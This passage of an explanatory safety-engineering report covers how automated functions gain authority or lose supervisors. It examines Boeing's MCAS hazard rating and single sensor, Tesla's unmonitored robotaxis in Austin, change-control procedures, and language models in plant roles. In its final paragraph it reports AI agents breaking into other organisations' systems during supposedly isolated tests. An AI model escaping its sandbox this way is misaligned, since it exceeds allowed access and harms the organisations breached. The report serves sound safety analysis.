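| A human supervisor disappears | A remote operator who watched two vehicles now watches ten | The staff rota has changed |
| Advice becomes routine instruction | Radiologists stop opening scans that a triage program ranks low | People accept nearly every suggestion, or decide faster than they could check it |
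| The operational design domain grows | Vehicles built for the warehouse start crossing the yard in the rain | New routes, shifts or seasons appear in the records |
| Another function uses the output | The door controls start to read the detector's signal | A new program receives the data |

Software records would probably show the new braking limit and the new link to the doors. In the other examples the software can stay the same, so a procedure that checks only for software changes will miss them.

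### How MCAS gained authority

Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. Both involved a flight-control function that had gained authority during development. The main official accounts are KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), by Indonesia's accident investigators, and JATR's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by a team from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities.

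The MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handles with its nose high. Boeing therefore added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that lowers the nose by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail. MCAS works only in manual flight with the flaps retracted, when the angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) is high.

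Boeing first designed MCAS to work at high speeds and move the stabiliser by at most 0.6°. During flight tests the aircraft behaved unacceptably near a stall at low speed, so Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and allowed it to move the stabiliser by up to 2.5°.

| | High speed | Low speed |
|---|---|---|
| Largest movement per activation | 0.6° | 2.5° |
| Time this takes at 0.27° per second | 2.2 s | 9.3 s |
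| Boeing simulated a false activation to the limit | Yes | No |
| Boeing's system safety assessment covered it | Yes | No |

The safety assessment stopped at Revision C of the software requirements, which contained only the high-speed values. JATR found no documented safety analysis of the MCAS software after that revision, although Revision D added the low speeds and the FAA certified the aircraft with Revision E. According to the Anchorage Daily News article *Indonesia's devastating final report blames Boeing 737 MAX design* (2019), the new limit allowed far more movement than the original safety assessment specified.

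Boeing left the assessment unchanged because it considered high speed the critical case. There is some physical basis for this, since the force on a stabiliser grows roughly with the square of the speed, so 2.5° at half the speed has about the same effect as 0.6° at full speed. But that comparison covers only a single activation. When a pilot uses the electric trim switches to move the stabiliser back, MCAS resets and can act again five seconds later. If the pilot has only partly corrected the first movement, the next one adds to what remains, and an aircraft that is descending also picks up speed.

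### The hazard rating and the single sensor

Boeing rated a false MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", meaning it could reduce control or increase the crew's workload. Because the rating was only major, Boeing did not have to draw up a fault tree or analyse the failure modes in detail.

The rating relied on Boeing's assumption that the pilots would notice the movement, respond within three seconds by pulling back on the control column, and then trim the aircraft to remove the remaining force. With a limit of 0.6°, the stabiliser would have stopped within those three seconds, but with the higher limit it would have moved 0.81° by then and could continue for another six seconds.

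This reasoning was circular. Boeing rated the hazard as moderate because pilots would correct it, and that rating then meant Boeing did not have to provide any other protection. JS-SSA's guide to the military standard avoids this problem by grading severity before counting any mitigation.

The rating also made a single sensor acceptable. The aircraft has two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one on each flight. KNKT reports 25 false stall warnings, mostly from faults in these sensors, in more than 240 million flight hours on 737s, or about 10⁻⁷ per hour. The usual aviation limits per hour are 10⁻⁵ for a major failure, 10⁻⁷ for a hazardous one and 10⁻⁹ for a catastrophic one. A single sensor therefore easily met the limit for a major failure but would have exceeded the limit for a catastrophic one by a factor of a hundred.

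Where Boeing did rate an MCAS failure as hazardous, it used a probability of 10⁻³ that the aircraft would be in the relevant part of its flight envelope. The system itself then needed a failure probability of only 10⁻⁴ to meet the 10⁻⁷ target. JATR notes that this is not a standard way to show compliance.

Boeing had evidence against its assumption about pilots. According to the US House committee report quoted in Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds*, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to a false activation in a simulator and found the condition "catastrophic". CBS News dates this test to 2012 and says Boeing noted the outcome in six internal reports over several years. Boeing did not tell the FAA, and no rule specifically required it to.

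On the Lion Air aircraft that crashed on 29 October 2018, a replacement sensor read about 21° too high. The crew of the previous flight faced the same fault and took 3 minutes and 40 seconds to understand it. They switched off the electric trim and landed safely. On the next flight, the captain pulled back within two seconds of the first MCAS activation, as Boeing had assumed, but MCAS ran for ten seconds before he used the trim switches. After repeated activations that the crew had not fully trimmed out, the first officer was pulling with 103 lb, more than the 75 lb that the regulations allow for short periods.

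The pilots were also dealing with several other alarms from the same sensor, and neither their manuals nor their training mentioned MCAS. KNKT criticises the airline's maintenance and the crew's coordination too, so MCAS was not the only cause. But a safeguard that depends on the crew has to work even when maintenance has gone wrong.

### The reassessment that Boeing did not make

Under the FAA's Changed Product Rule, a manufacturer that modifies an approved aircraft has to reassess the parts it changes and the parts those changes affect, but not the rest. JATR concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed this rule. The rule works well for separate changes but does not adequately cover their cumulative effects, the integration of systems or human factors.

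Nobody assessed MCAS as one complete function. Its description was spread over several documents, many of them revisions of papers for the older 737, and Boeing did not update the certification plans when it extended MCAS to low speeds. The FAA at first kept the MCAS safety documents for its own review, then delegated them to Boeing's in-house certification staff. JATR believes more FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design.

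A new role description at Revision D would have been quite different from the first one. The maximum output was four times larger. MCAS could now act during a slow climb after take-off, when there was little height to recover, and the pilots had to stop it before several activations added up. Each of these changes, like the simulator result, was a reason to reopen the hazard rating.

Reopening the whole assessment after every software revision would be expensive, and engineers would soon treat it as a formality. JATR's members recommend evaluating every change in the context of the whole aircraft, with effort proportionate to its effect on the aircraft. A workable rule would be to repeat the hazard rating whenever a change raises a limit on the system's authority, adds operating conditions or requires more of a person. JATR's members also recommend a safety team independent of the designers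 that can influence the design.

The FAA's own review (2021) lists the single sensor and the repeated commands as its first two safety issues. *Boeing, FAA Failures To Blame For 737 Max Crashes* (Claims Journal, 2020) reports that the FAA required MCAS to take data from two sensors before the aircraft could return to service.

### Robotaxis without safety monitors

MCAS gained authority while the pilots stayed. Tesla instead changed the role of its robotaxi software in Austin, Texas, by removing the person who could correct it.

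When Tesla's robotaxi service began in June 2025, each car had a safety monitor in the front passenger seat. Tesla began tests without one in December. Klender reports in *Tesla launches public Robotaxi rides in Austin with no Safety Monitor* that employees took the first of these rides and paying passengers followed in January 2026. Tesla started with a few unmonitored cars among a larger monitored fleet, according to Geo News' *Elon Musk's Tesla robotaxi expanded to Austin without human safety drivers*.

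Observers also saw a second car following the unmonitored taxis. BGR's *Tesla's Robotaxis No Longer Have Safety Drivers In This US City* notes that nobody had officially confirmed its purpose. If someone in the second car could stop the taxi, they were still a supervisor, though with a worse view. Otherwise, the car could only collect evidence.

These steps limited how many people an error could affect, but they are not a public criterion for removing the monitor, such as a maximum number of interventions per mile. Regulators did not impose one either. US federal rules do not require a driving system to be approved before it carries passengers. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) collects crash reports and can act if it finds a defect. Texas passed a law in 2025 that requires state authorisation for driverless commercial services, but the requirement took effect only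 after these rides had begun. In California, where the rules are stricter, Tesla had to keep a person in the driver's seat.

| Period | Supervision | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|
| July to November 2025 | Monitor in each car | 9 in about 500,000 miles |
| December 2025 and January 2026 | Monitor in most cars | 5 |
| About two months from the launch of the Cybercab in September 2026 | Driverless service, and tests with a driver | 8 |

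The first row comes from Jacobs, *Tesla Robotaxis are crashing more often than human drivers, data shows*. The second comes from CBS News, *Tesla robotaxis involved in 14 crashes since launching in Austin, Texas*, which reports no injuries in those five crashes. *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026) is the source for the eight crashes of the Cybercab, a new model that Tesla designed as a driverless taxi. Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi* reports that four of these happened in driverless service at no more than about 8 km/h. The two with reported injuries happened during faster tests with a driver on board.

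These figures do not show whether removing the monitor made the service more dangerous, because the crash totals do not include how many miles the cars drove without one. The newsletter article *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026) says that robotaxi crashes have risen faster than miles driven, but a personal newsletter is weak evidence.

The early unmonitored fleet was also too small to settle the question. Jalopnik's *Tesla's 'Fleet' Of Unsupervised Robotaxis In Texas Appears To Have Been Cut* puts it at eight cars at most, and later perhaps four. To show with 95% confidence that unmonitored cars crash no more than once in 55,000 miles, the monitored fleet's rate, they would have to drive about 165,000 miles without a crash. Four cars each driving 100 miles a day would need nearly 14 months. However, *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around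 Austin unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026) reports that the whole Austin fleet appeared to be running unsupervised by August 2026.

Even a long record with monitors on board would not have been enough, because it reflects the combined performance of the software and the monitors. Suppose monitors had prevented one crash every 20,000 miles. Without them, there would have been about one crash every 15,000 miles instead of one every 55,000. Before removing a supervisor, it is therefore most important to know how many accidents the supervisor prevented, which crash reports leave out.

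Remote operators need their own analysis, because an operator who can drive the car is a controller as well as a safeguard. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* describes two crashes in which a remote operator was driving, one into a metal fence and one into a construction barricade. A monitor was in the car both times, but once the monitor is gone, nobody in the car can correct the operator.

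### Procedures that catch a role change

Several procedures can prompt engineers to repeat the allocation, and they differ mainly in what sets them off.

| Procedure | Trigger | Role change it can easily miss |
|---|---|---|
| Change-impact analysis | Someone proposes a modification | A change in staffing or habits that nobody reports as a modification |
| Predetermined change control plan | The manufacturer wants to make a change that the plan describes | Users who rely on the device in a new way |
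| Safety performance indicator | A measurement crosses its threshold | Anything that nobody measures |
| Safety case kept current | New evidence contradicts a claim, or a review date arrives | An assumption that nobody wrote down |

In a change-impact analysis, engineers trace a proposed modification to every requirement, hazard, interface and test it could affect. IEC 61508 requires it before anyone modifies a safety-related system, and the engineers then return to the earliest development step that the change affects. The analysis can fail even when someone considers the change. In its decision about Revision D, Boeing asked whether low speed was worse than the worst case it had already studied, but not whether the pilots' task had changed. It helps to put the five entries of the role description on the change form, and to require the form for changes to staffing, routes and data links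 as well as to software.

A manufacturer normally needs a new review from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it makes a significant change to a medical device. Under a 2022 law, it can instead submit a predetermined change control plan with the original application. The plan describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and their benefits and risks. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan.

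A plan for the program that moves suspicious brain scans up a radiologist's queue might allow retraining for a new type of scanner if the program still finds at least 95% of strokes in a fresh set of scans. The plan could not allow the program to start choosing treatments, because changes have to stay within the device's intended use. It also does not cover a hospital that begins to treat a low place in the queue as a diagnosis, since the manufacturer has changed nothing.

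Safety performance indicators come from UL 4600, a US standard for self-driving vehicles and other autonomous products. The standard requires a safety case, which is an assurance case for the safety of the whole product. Each indicator links a measurement and its threshold to a particular claim in that case. When the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is in doubt, even if nobody has been hurt.

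On the factory vehicles with a scanner, a suitable claim is that the detector misses at most 1% of people. With the illustrative figures from the worked allocation, a fleet of 100 vehicles would have about four scanner stops a month. If the threshold were ten stops, the monthly count would reach it by chance about once in eight years. If the detector's miss rate doubled, the count would have about a one-in-three chance of reaching the threshold each month. Removing the gate would raise the count to about 40 a month, so the same indicator would also reveal that change.

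Indicators can be used before a system enters operation. If Boeing had set a three-second threshold for its claim about pilot response, the response time in the simulator test would have exceeded it about five years before certification.

Keeping a safety case current means that someone owns each claim and revises it when the evidence changes. An accident, a crossed threshold, a modification or a date can trigger the revision. British rules for offshore oil and gas installations require the operator to revise the safety case for a material change and to review it thoroughly at least every five years. Five years is far too long for a learned system that receives monthly updates, but fixed review dates are still useful because they catch slow changes that no single event reveals. At each review, someone should watch the system in use and compare people's actual behaviour with the role description.

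### General-purpose models in safety-critical roles

All these procedures rely on someone knowing the original role. The developer of a general-purpose model, such as a large language model, usually does not know it, because one customer may use the model to write advertisements and another to summarise maintenance records at a chemical plant.

ISO 26262 already deals with a milder form of this problem. A supplier can develop a component without a particular vehicle in mind, but it has to state its assumptions about the vehicle, and the carmaker checks them. A language-model developer can describe what the model does well or badly, but cannot list the hazards of every use.

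The allocation therefore falls to whoever gives the model its role. A company that sells a handover tool built on the model has to specify the role and provide evidence for it, and the plant has to check that its use matches that role. If the plant's staff start using a general chatbot for handovers, the plant has to do all of this itself. The EU's AI Act divides the duties similarly. A company that changes the purpose of a general-purpose AI system so that it becomes high-risk takes on the duties of a provider, while model developers have to document their models' capabilities and limitations for companies that build on them.

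To make the allocation, the deployer needs to know:

- which version of the model it is using, and how much notice it will get before that version changes or disappears
- how often the model makes errors on similar tasks, and where the test data came from
- the longest response times and outages, as well as the averages
- which tools, accounts and networks the model can reach
- which other products on the site use the same model, since they may make the same mistake at the same time
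- which uses the developer prohibits or has not tested

Suppose the chemical plant uses a model to summarise the log at each change of shift. At first, the incoming operators read the log and use the summary to find things quickly. After a few months, most of them read only the summary. If it leaves out that a relief valve is away for repair, they may start a pump that depends on that valve. The model's summary now effectively determines what the operators know, although nobody has changed the model's instructions or access.

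The plant can test for omissions by running old logs through the model. As with the person detector, ruling out a 1% failure rate takes 299 independent safety-relevant entries without an omission. The plant has to repeat the test whenever the developer changes the model, so it should keep a set of logs for it. If the developer can replace the model without notice, a good result is only weak evidence that next week's summaries will be complete.

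A deployer without enough information can keep the model away from the safety function, as usage level D requires. OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed in 2026 that AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems during supposedly isolated tests, so the deployer has to test the segregation in practice. At the plant, testers could try to reach the control network from the model's account. They should also check whether operators still read the original log.
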